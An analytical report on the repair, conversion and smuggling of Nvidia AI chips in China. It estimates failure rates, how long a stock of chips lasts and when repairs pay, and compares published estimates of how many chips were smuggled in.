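Other Chinese workshops move far more processors between boards than any known repair firm does, although the cards they work on are not broken. In October 2026 the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC shared a video of a workshop in China with hundreds of RTX 5090s. According to Nguyễn (2026), in *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip*, the technicians take the coolers off nearly new cards, remove the processor and all 32 gigabytes of memory, clean the parts, apply new solder and mount them on a custom board. The new card is about two slots thick and blows hot air out of the back of the server, so several fit side by side. Gaming versions are usually too bulky for that.

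Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* reported the same kind of conversion with the previous generation of cards and included photographs of pallets of cards waiting to be converted. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes earlier footage of 5090s in a more automated factory, where robotic arms remove the parts and machines place and solder them on the new boards.

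The total number of conversions is much less certain. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) repeats an estimate by Tom's Hardware that workshops convert thousands of cards a day, but the estimate is based on the leaked footage, which shows hundreds. At the Zhengzhou workshop's pace of two hours a card, converting 2,000 cards a day would take 500 technicians working eight hours each. The estimate is not absurd, because one person can work on several cards while they heat and cool, and machines are faster still. But that output would require many workshops like the one in the video, or a few large automated factories.

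Even at the lower figure, the conversions show that removing and resoldering a large processor is routine work in China, and that Chinese suppliers can design and build new boards for Nvidia's processors. This makes it more likely that the better repair firms can move a working H100 package from a broken board to a donor board.

The conversions fall well short of showing that most broken H100s can be repaired. The conversion workshops start with working parts. According to Wccftech's *A huge inventory of GeForce RTX 5090 are getting turned into AI*, one of them tests every card before taking it apart. A repair firm has to find an unknown fault and may discover that the package is dead. The converters also handle one model in bulk, so they can tune their heating to it and spread the cost of ruined cards over a large batch. If a memory chip fails, they can replace it separately, which is impossible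 with HBM. Their finished cards plug into a standard slot, while an H100 module needs a matching baseboard before it can be tested.

Some A100s in Hong Kong are Nvidia data-centre modules that someone has adapted to a form Nvidia never sold. Vinci Chow, an academic who runs servers at a university there, showed GamersNexus an A100 in the casing of an ordinary plug-in card. Software identifies it as the SXM version, which is made to bolt to a baseboard. Another of his rebuilt A100s has a fault in one of its three high-speed links to other chips. He paid less for it than for a sound one, and he said the fault makes no difference to someone using just one GPU. Chow guesses that the builders combined spare or rejected modules with spare casings, which they could have done without desoldering any chips.

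## How often the chips fail and how long repair keeps them working

Estimates of how often Nvidia's AI chips fail range from less than 1 per cent a year to about 50 per cent. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of failure. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer, and recorded both errors that ended users' jobs and chips that operators replaced. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports Meta's count of the faults that interrupted training of its 2024 model Llama 3. In the Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, people in the Chinese industry estimated how long a chip lasts before it needs repair.

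| Source | Chips | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 chips per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues | 1,056 A100s and H100s | The operators replaced the chip | 0.45 |
| Cui and colleagues | The same | A GPU error ended a user's job | About 10 |
| 3DTested, on Meta | 16,384 H100s | A chip or memory fault stopped the training run | About 9 |
| BNN Bloomberg | Nvidia chips in China | The chip needs repair | 20 to 50 |

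The failure rate that matters for the repair trade is the share of working chips that develop a fault needing bench repair or replacement within a year. Bench repair means work on a chip removed from its server, so faults that a restart fixes don't count. Delta's replacement figure comes closest to this definition, but conditions there were much gentler than those the Chinese sources describe.

### Replacements and interruptions

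Cui and colleagues followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, both up to March 2025. The chips ran for 11.7 million hours in total, equivalent to one chip running for about 1,340 years. In that time the operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. That is a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year (roughly 0.4 per cent for the A100s and 0.8 per cent for the H100s). With only six replacements, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 per cent for the two models together, and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s.

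Delta's logs contain 16,642 serious GPU errors, about 2,800 for every chip replaced. Nearly two thirds were memory-management errors, which a bug in a user's program can cause. Excluding those, Cui and colleagues list 134 jobs that failed because of a GPU error, though they may have counted a job twice if it hit two kinds of error. That is about 10 failed jobs per 100 chips a year, more than 20 times the replacement rate on the same machines.

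Meta's figure is also a count of interruptions. Its run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, or about 2,420 chip-years, and had 419 unexpected failures. GPUs or their HBM caused half of these, about 210, which is a rate of just under 9 per cent a year. The training used all the chips at once, so a fault that disabled one would normally have stopped the run, and the count probably missed few serious faults. But it also includes faults that a reset fixed.

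For fairly new H100s in a well-run data centre, 9 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the failure rate than to a best estimate. If Meta had the same ratio of replacements to interruptions as Delta, its replacement rate was about 0.4 per cent. Delta's ratio is based on only six replacements, so it is weak evidence, but it does show that counting every interruption as a broken chip would be misleading.

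### The Chinese estimate

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. That means 20 to 50 per cent of chips fail each year if the sources meant the average time to a repair, or 14 to 35 per cent if they meant the age by which half the chips have failed.

Both conversions assume the estimate is accurate, but it may not be. Repairers see only the chips that break, so even if most of those are two to five years old, the overall failure rate could be almost anything. The H100 model was also less than three years old in July 2025, so the upper end of the range must come from A100s, older products or guesswork.

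The sources' commercial interests are harder to judge because Reuters doesn't identify which of its sources gave the estimate. A repair firm gains if owners expect their chips to break, but that expectation hurts a trader selling used chips.

### Why chips in China probably fail more often than Delta's

Even allowing for all this, the chips in China probably fail several times as often as Delta's. Reuters' sources said that some had been running around the clock for years, which had raised failure rates. By comparison, Delta's A100s were busy 51 per cent of the time on average and its H100s 41 per cent.

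Delta's chips are also water-cooled, which keeps them at an average of 37 to 40°C, and none exceeded 49°C. Many H100 servers use fans instead, and their chips often run at 60 to 80°C under heavy load. Large temperature swings strain the solder and connectors. Cui and colleagues note that when a server loses communication with a GPU, the cause is often a loose connection or a contact that failed after repeated heating and cooling.

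Delta's H100s never lost contact in this way, but they are part of Nvidia's GH200, which joins the GPU closely to a central processor. An H100 module in an ordinary server depends on connectors that can work loose, and a smuggled module may have passed through several warehouses before anyone in China switched it on.

Another difference is that Delta's operators had already replaced the weak chips, whereas the buyer of a weak smuggled chip has to repair it or write it off. Electronics tend to fail more often when new or old than in between. Serious errors were nearly ten times as frequent during Delta's testing period as afterwards, and the six replacements do not include any made during testing. An earlier version of the study, also called *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), covers 848 GPUs of the A100's generation. Six of these GPUs had memory errors that the chip can detect but not correct, mostly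 during testing, and the operators probably replaced them. That is 0.7 per cent of the GPUs, which is higher than the later annual replacement rate.

Used and rebuilt chips add to the problem because buyers often cannot tell how long a chip has run or how many times it has been repaired. Without Nvidia's engineers to help diagnose faults, some owners probably send workshops chips that need only a reset or a new cable. Workshops would count these jobs as repairs, but they are not failures in the sense used here.

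Nobody has published a failure rate for a known group of chips in China. For the stock as a whole, a rate near 9 per cent seems more plausible than 35 per cent, the middle of the range Reuters' sources gave. The rate could be well above 9 per cent for the older A100s and well below it for H100s bought new and cooled properly.

### How long a stock of chips lasts

A simple model shows how much repair extends the life of these chips. Suppose a country has a fixed stock of working chips and no more arrive. Each year a fraction *f* of the working chips fails, and workshops return a fraction *p* of the failed ones to service. The rest become scrap, so the stock shrinks at a rate of *f*(1 − *p*) a year. After *t* years the share still working is

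e^(−*f*(1 − *p*)*t*)

and half the stock has gone after

ln 2 / (*f*(1 − *p*)) years,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With a failure rate of 9 per cent and no repair, that half-life is 0.693 / 0.09, or 7.7 years. If workshops save 80 per cent of failed chips, only 1.8 per cent of the stock is lost each year and the half-life rises to 39 years.

| Failure rate | No repair | Half of repairs succeed | 80 per cent succeed |
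| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 per cent: half-life | 7.7 years | 15 years | 39 years |
| 9 per cent: working after five years | 64 per cent | 80 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 35 per cent: half-life | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 9.9 years |
| 35 per cent: working after five years | 17 per cent | 42 per cent | 70 per cent |

The formula continuously applies the same failure rate to the chips still working, so fewer fail as the stock shrinks. At an annual rate of 35 per cent without repair, about 30 per cent of the original chips therefore stop working in the first year.

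Repair matters most when chips fail often. At the lower failure rate, most of the stock would still be working after five years without any repair. At the higher rate, 17 per cent would still be working without repair, compared with 70 per cent if 80 per cent of repairs succeeded.

The 80 per cent success rate is an assumption, since no repair firm has published a tested rate for AI chips. It is probably too high for H100s. Both H100s that Delta replaced had memory faults, and a workshop in Shenzhen would probably have had to scrap them or find a donor package, because it cannot replace HBM. The four A100s that would not start may have had dead processors, or only a failed power component, which a competent workshop can replace.

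Delta's H100s also had more memory problems than its A100s. Cui and colleagues found one uncorrectable memory error for every 88,768 hours an H100 ran, or about one every ten years, compared with one every 32 years for an A100. Both models can remap up to 512 failing rows, even though the H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and these A100s have 40. Eight attempts to swap in a spare row failed on the H100s in 146 days, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of spares. None failed on the A100s in 895 days. So as H100s replace A100s in China, workshops may be unable to fix a growing share of faults.

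The model's failure rate and repair success rate must also use the same definition of failure. Both rates are higher if a failure is anything that stops a job, since a restart fixes most of those problems, than if it is only a fault that requires removing the chip. Combining Meta's 9 per cent, which includes faults fixed by a reset, with a workshop's success rate on chips that a reset couldn't fix would exaggerate how quickly the stock disappears. The rate at which chips become scrap determines the half-life, and someone with good records could measure that rate directly without knowing the other two.

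### Why 39 years is not a forecast

The model assumes that the failure rate stays constant for as long as the chips exist, but the evidence for that covers only short periods, so its projection that half of today's H100s will still be working in the 2060s should not be relied on. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the GPU error rate at Delta after testing ended, but they had less than two and a half years of data on the A100s and five months on the H100s. Reuters' sources, whose oldest A100s had been in use for longer, said that failures were increasing.

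Even a gradual rise in the failure rate greatly shortens the chips' half-life. Suppose the rate starts at 9 per cent and rises by five percentage points each year, passing 30 per cent in the fifth year. If workshops still save 80 per cent of the failed chips, the half-life falls from 39 years to about 10. The five-point rise is only an illustration, but some wear is certain, and its effect grows with the length of the forecast.

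The success rate will probably fall as well. A repaired chip is no newer than before and still has any worn solder joints the technician didn't replace, so it may soon develop a different fault. Each round of heating also risks damaging the package or the board.

The supply of donor modules also limits repair. If most modules fail in the same place, making one working module out of two broken ones becomes harder as the stock ages. For example, a workshop with 50 good boards and 50 dead packages can't build a working module from them.

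A chip may become obsolete before it fails beyond repair. A working A100 is of little use if its owner's new model needs more memory than the chip has, or if a newer chip does the same work for less than the cost of the A100's electricity. Obsolete chips remain in the country, however. An owner might leave an obsolete server in a storeroom, and someone could bring it back into service if prices rose.

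### When a repair is worth its price

An owner with a broken chip can pay for a repair or scrap it. Suppose the repair costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and would restore a chip worth *V*. If the owner pays whether or not it works, the repair is worthwhile when

*c* < *pV*

A repair that costs $2,000 and succeeds half the time therefore makes sense only if a working chip is worth more than $4,000. A broken chip is also worth some amount, *S*, for parts. If a failed repair leaves those parts intact, the condition becomes *c* < *p*(*V* − *S*), which makes repair slightly less attractive. Repair is more attractive if the firm charges little for failed attempts, as Ensei says it does.

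*V* depends on the owner. For a trader, it is the resale price, less a discount if the buyer learns of the repair. For a company renting out computing power, it is what the chip will earn before it fails again. A company with seven working chips in an eight-chip server may value the last one at more than an eighth of the server's price, because software written for eight chips may not run well on seven.

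In June 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that five-year-old servers with A100s, the oldest of the chips, had roughly tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip, up from about $3,400. Both figures somewhat overstate the price of the chip alone because they include the server's other parts.

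The larger Shenzhen firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair in July 2025. When an A100 was worth $3,400, a $2,800 repair was worthwhile only if it had at least an 82 per cent chance of success. At $10,000, a 28 per cent chance is enough. Many A100s that owners would have scrapped in 2025 therefore became worth repairing in 2026, and some already scrapped may have become worth retrieving. Repair prices have probably risen too, which would offset part of this gain.

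At the June price, the cost of electricity is little reason for an owner to retire an A100. The chip draws up to 400 watts. If cooling and the rest of the server add another 200 watts, a year of constant use takes about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 0.65 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs around 3,400 yuan, or less than $500.

### Blackwell prices in 2026

The price of Nvidia's newest servers rose even faster. An eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit*, which recounts a Reuters report. Citing four industry sources, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* that the price had reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by the end of April 2026. They attributed the increase to strong demand and a smuggling crackdown that was shrinking supply. In June,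 OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, quoting the Financial Times, put the price at more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million).

Most of the increase came after that. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a price of $2.8 million in early November. Later that month, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found servers for sale at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. On 3 December, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cited a South China Morning Post figure of $3 million.

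These are mostly asking prices, and it is unclear how many servers have sold at the highest prices. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers were out of stock and that buyers who needed servers immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. The shortage of new chips thus raises the value of older chips, including broken ones.

Rents are a useful check on the sale prices. In the spring, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Benzinga. At that rent, ignoring running costs, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years, while one who pays $3 million (about 21 million yuan) would need more than nine. Rents in China have risen since then, by almost 10 per cent between mid-November and early December alone, 方 reports. Unless they also climbed steeply over the summer, the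 latest asking prices are hard to justify by rental income.

Repairing a B300 is worth trying even at low odds of success, whichever measure of the chip's value is right. No Chinese firm has published a price for repairing one, but the second Shenzhen firm's rate of 10 per cent of the original price would come to about $7,000, based on the American server price of $550,000 in April. At $3 million per server, each chip is worth about $375,000, so a repair would need only a 2 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. If the chip is valued instead at a year's rent from the spring contracts, about $40,000, the repair would need an 18 per cent chance.

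| Chip | Approximate value of a working chip | Assumed repair price | Lowest chance of success worth paying for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, late 2025 | $3,400 | $1,400 to $2,800 | 41 to 82 per cent |
| A100, June 2026 | $10,000 | $1,400 to $2,800 | 14 to 28 per cent |
| H200, October 2026 | $105,000 | $2,000 to $8,000 | 2 to 8 per cent |
| B300, December 2026 | $375,000 | $7,000 | 2 per cent |

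The H200 row combines the Chinese server price of 6 million yuan with Ensei's advertised repair prices. For both newer models, repair now depends on whether a workshop has the skill and the parts, and is no longer limited by the owner's willingness to pay. For the B300, there is no good evidence yet that any workshop in China has both.

High prices should help workshops get better at repairing B300s. If a workshop had a 10 per cent chance of fixing a B300, it could pay $30,000 for a broken one, spend $7,000 on the work and roughly break even over many attempts. That gives workshops a strong reason to collect donor modules, buy better equipment and learn how the boards work, and it makes owners unlikely to throw broken B300s away.

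The success rate in the survival model is the share of failed chips that owners send for repair, multiplied by the share of those that workshops fix. It depends partly on price, because owners scrap the difficult cases when chips are cheap, and the stock then shrinks faster. The 2026 crackdown on smuggling slowed the arrival of new chips, but it also raised prices, which probably lengthened the working lives of the chips already in China.

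The effect could reverse if the price of an A100 fell back to its late-2025 level. Many repairs would then no longer be worth the money, and owners would start scrapping chips that a workshop could have fixed. Either of two developments could bring the price down. President Trump has said that the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is available, according to 方. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have also begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips.

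## What repair volumes say about the number of chips

Reuters treated the growth of the repair trade as a sign of large-scale smuggling. Researchers might also be able to estimate how many chips are in use from the number of repairs, the failure rate and the share of broken chips that reach independent workshops. Nobody knows any of these three figures well, but even a rough result would be a valuable independent check on existing estimates of the number of smuggled chips, which are based on court cases and market reports.

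### From repairs to a stock of chips

Suppose *N* chips are working in China, and each year a fraction *f* of them develops a fault that needs bench repair or replacement. If owners send a fraction *q* of the faulty chips to independent firms, the firms receive *R* = *fqN* chips a year, so

*N* = *R* / (*f* × *q*)

If independent firms repaired 9,000 chips a year, 9 per cent of chips failed each year and owners sent every faulty chip to these firms, there would be 100,000 working chips. If owners sent only half of their faulty chips, there would be 200,000.

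No published estimate appears to use this method, so the figures below are illustrative and should not be quoted as findings. *N* includes every chip the firms might repair, whether its owner bought it lawfully or from a smuggler.

The only evidence on *R* comes from the two Shenzhen firms in the BNN Bloomberg story. At 500 and 200 chips a month, they could together repair 8,400 a year. Nobody has reported volumes for the other ten or so firms. If all twelve repaired 200 a month, the total would be 28,800 a year, and at 500 a month it would be 72,000. TechRadar got its figure of tens of thousands of chips a year by the same multiplication as the 72,000.

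The table sets *q* to 1, so every faulty chip goes to an independent firm. Its failure rates are the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer (0.45 per cent), the rate at which chip faults interrupted Meta's training run (9 per cent), and the two ends of the range that Chinese industry sources gave Reuters.

| Repairs a year | *f* = 0.45% | *f* = 9% | *f* = 20% | *f* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
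| 8,400 (two firms) | 1.9 million | 93,000 | 42,000 | 17,000 |
| 28,800 (twelve firms at 200 a month) | 6.4 million | 320,000 | 144,000 | 58,000 |
| 72,000 (twelve firms at 500 a month) | 16 million | 800,000 | 360,000 | 144,000 |

The estimates range from 17,000 to 16 million chips, a ratio of almost a thousand. Most of this spread comes from the failure rate, *f*, whose highest value is 111 times its lowest. The highest value of *R* is less than nine times the lowest. Even an exact count of repairs would leave the number of chips uncertain by a factor of about 100.

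Excluding Delta's rate, which comes from cool, lightly used chips, narrows the range considerably. The remaining rates differ by a factor of five to six and imply a stock of between 17,000 and 800,000 chips. A rate of 9 per cent, which seems the most plausible of these for the stock as a whole, implies between 93,000 and 800,000.

### Errors that make the number too high

Both Shenzhen firms quoted maximums. If they work at half that pace, the estimate of *N* halves too. Reporters are also more likely to find big firms that advertise than small ones that don't, so applying even the lower figure to all twelve may make the estimate too high.

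The number of repair jobs in a year can overstate the number of chips that failed that year. A chip repaired twice in the same year counts twice. If a quarter of a firm's jobs were on chips it had already fixed that year, the estimate would be a third too high. Chips that only needed a reset or a new cable also inflate the count. There may also have been a backlog. The larger firm started on AI chips in late 2024, and some of its early customers had presumably kept dead chips for a year or more because they had nowhere to take them.

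The biggest problem with using repair volumes to estimate smuggling is that repair shops also receive lawfully bought chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that model worldwide and China's share of the sales is partly guesswork.

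The first three models add up to about 435,000 chips, nearly all of which were out of warranty or close to it by the time Reuters spoke to the repairers. If 9 per cent failed each year, about 39,000 chips a year would need repair, more than four times what the two Shenzhen firms can handle together. Going by volume alone, China's repair firms could have been this busy without any smuggled chips.

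The H20s make the problem worse, though probably not by much so far. Most were still under warranty in 2025, so their owners could ask for official service. But there are so many H20s that if only 1 per cent went to independent firms each year, they would add 15,000 repairs a year.

The two firms say they mostly fix H100s, which points to smuggling because Nvidia never sold H100s freely in China. If "mostly" means more than half, at least 4,200 of their 8,400 repairs are H100s, which implies at least 47,000 working H100s at a 9 per cent failure rate. This estimate is much more useful than one based on total repairs, but it still assumes that the firms work at full capacity and don't count H800s as H100s. The two chips are nearly identical, and a technician might not distinguish them when talking to a reporter. Lawful H800s alone could account for about 10,000 repairs a year.

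### Errors that make it too low

Setting *q* to 1 is certainly wrong, because some broken chips never reach an independent firm. A large internet company has its own hardware engineers, who can move working parts between broken servers or keep a stock of spares. Owners also scrap chips. At late 2025 prices, a difficult repair on an A100 could cost most of what the working chip was worth, so some owners would not have tried. If independent firms receive only a quarter of all faulty chips, every figure in the table has to be multiplied by four.

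The estimate also depends on what the firms count as a repair. If the larger firm's 500 chips a month are only those it fixed, it received more than that. At a success rate of 50 per cent, it would have received 1,000, and the estimate would double. The number of firms could also be too low, since it comes from two competitors in Shenzhen who may know little about workshops elsewhere.

Blackwell chips hardly appear in the repair figures. B200s had been reaching China for only a few months when Reuters did its interviews, and chips typically run for years before breaking. Chips with early defects are an exception, but the workshops may not have known how to fix them. Leaving out B200s understates the smuggled chips' total computing power more than their number, because a B200 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

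Some of these errors make the table's figures too high and others make them too low, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. If the firms work at half their stated capacity and receive half of all faulty chips, the two errors cancel exactly. If they work at full capacity and receive a tenth of all faulty chips, the figures are too low by a factor of ten. No one has published evidence favouring either case.

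### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Other estimates start from the smugglers and sellers. The earliest of the main ones is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2023 the same two researchers had given even odds that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. After a year of press investigations, they raised their median estimate for 2024 to about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

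Their model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting number of chips, and repeats this many times to give a range of estimates. According to CNAS, it covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some on to China. The inputs include the number of such fronts and the size of their orders.

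Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and brokers can advertise servers they haven't bought yet. One Chinese start-up founder guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024, which is of the same order.

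The paper overstates its model's results when it says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The model's distribution has a median of 140,000 and a low end near 10,000, which leaves a substantial chance that the number was below 100,000.

### Epoch AI's two models

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one H100. An A100 counts as roughly 0.3 H100e and a B200 as about 2.5. The median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had. The median estimate for the number of chips is about 466,000.

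Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. Its diversion model starts with chips diverted from authorised buyers outside China. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 such chips, or 282,000 H100e, excluding attempts known to have failed. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the H100e total.

The model then lowers the total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion in servers arrived. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips did. It also reduces the overall reported total to about 80 per cent. Finally, it raises the result to account for undiscovered smuggling.

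A simplified version shows how much the estimate depends on that last step. Adding the middle of the range for the two big cases to everything alleged in the others gives about 190,000 H100e. The reporting discount reduces this to about 150,000. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 25 per cent of diverted computing power has been detected, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 600,000, fairly close to the full model's median of 530,000. A detection rate of 80 per cent would give 190,000, and 10 per cent would give 1.5 million.

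Those two detection rates are the ends of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range, although a note to the report gives the upper end as 60 per cent. The median relies on studies of other crimes, which found that about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud are detected. Epoch AI argues that diversion should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. The argument is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Much like the repair calculation with *f* and *q*, this estimate divides a small observed number by a poorly known fraction.

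Epoch AI's resale model, adapted from the approach of Grunewald and Fist, multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, which is consistent with two press investigations that found more than 70 distributors and nearly 100 shops. It assumes annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington had stopped H20 sales. One reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

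Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their simulated outcomes, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either model. Averaging narrows a range in this way when the models' errors are largely independent, because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. But both models draw on several of the same smuggling cases, and much of their evidence comes from the same newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

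### ChinaTalk's estimate and how far the three agree

ChinaTalk estimates the total smuggled at about 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 193,500 to 1.35 million. It adds its own simulation for 2025, which has a median of 312,000, to the CNAS figure for 2024. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the allegations about Supermicro became public, so a single criminal case raised the 2025 estimate by 30 per cent.

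ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e because some of the chips are A100s. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, including its chip count for ChinaTalk, which is the sum of the two years. Intervals are in brackets.

| Estimate | Years covered | Chips | H100e |
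| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

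The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS estimate directly, Epoch AI draws on it for the resale model, and all three rely on the same few press investigations. If the reporters were misled about the size of the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. A check based on separate evidence would be more useful than a fourth simulation.

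### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data come closer to such a check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a difference of $3.2 billion.

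Smuggling would produce this pattern. Someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has good reason to disguise them there, but much less reason to do so when they reach China, which does not ban buying or selling them. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes 30 AI servers declared as electric components, which customs officers seized at Malaysia's main airport in October 2026. The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, which officials did not name. Malaysia has required permits for such shipments since 2025. Officials linked the cargo to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers.

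In the cases where Epoch AI lists a manufacturer's price, it works out to roughly $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, before any black-market premium. If the whole gap were servers at those prices, it would represent about 85,000 to 130,000 chips, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all routes. That is a plausible share for one important transit country.

But the gap does not prove that many chips were smuggled, because trade partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it thinks they are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained unrestricted chips or no AI chips at all. On the other hand, the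 gap leaves out anything that smugglers mislabelled at both ends. The gap supports the view that smuggling through Malaysia was large, but it is little help in estimating the national total.

Purchase records are an even weaker guide to the total. C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only chips the documents explicitly mention.

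### Whether the repair evidence narrows the range

Repair volumes are of little help in estimating the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's interval runs from 211,000 to 1.1 million chips, so the top is about five times the bottom. The repair calculation gives 93,000 to 800,000, a nearly ninefold range, even if the failure rate is exactly 9 per cent and every faulty chip goes to an independent firm. It also counts lawful chips along with smuggled ones. The two ranges overlap, but the repair range is wide enough to overlap with almost any reasonable estimate.

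The repair figures are weak evidence against the lowest estimates. The low end of the CNAS range is about 17,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. If those were the only smuggled chips in the country when the two Shenzhen firms were repairing at least 4,200 H100s a year, about a quarter of them would have had to fail each year. That rate is within the range Reuters' sources gave but well above 9 per cent. More chips arrived in early 2025, which weakens the argument, and the criminal cases are much stronger evidence against such a low number. Repair volumes don't set an upper limit, because independent firms might receive only a very small share of faulty chips.

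The formula is more useful for estimating the repair rate from the number of chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that smugglers had brought in about 300,000 chips by the middle of 2025, if the chips arrived evenly over the year. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 435,000 lawful A100s, A800s and H800s gives roughly 735,000 chips that Nvidia was unlikely to service. Between 8,400 and 72,000 repairs a year would mean that 1 to 10 per cent of these chips went to an independent firm each year.

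If chips in China failed as rarely as Delta's, 735,000 of them would produce only about 3,300 faults a year. That would not keep the two Shenzhen firms working at even half their stated capacity, let alone leave business for ten competitors. So either Delta's rate is too low for China, which heavier use and hotter servers there would explain, or the firms greatly exaggerate, or many of their jobs are minor ones that Delta would not have counted. A failure rate of 20 to 50 per cent would mean at least 147,000 faulty chips a year, about twice the most that a dozen firms could plausibly repair, and owners would have to be fixing or scrapping the rest themselves. The repair figures best fit a rate between Delta's and 20 per cent, though they cannot establish it.

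All three smuggling estimates count every chip that arrived, whether or not it still works, so the number in use also depends on repair. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips and says it is unclear how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix them. I applied the earlier survival formula for a fixed stock to Epoch AI's yearly medians. Without repair, 7 per cent of the smuggled chips would have stopped working by the end of 2025 if 9 per cent fail each year, or 25 per cent if 35 per cent fail each year. If workshops repaired 80 per cent of the failed chips, the loss would be 2 to 6 per cent.

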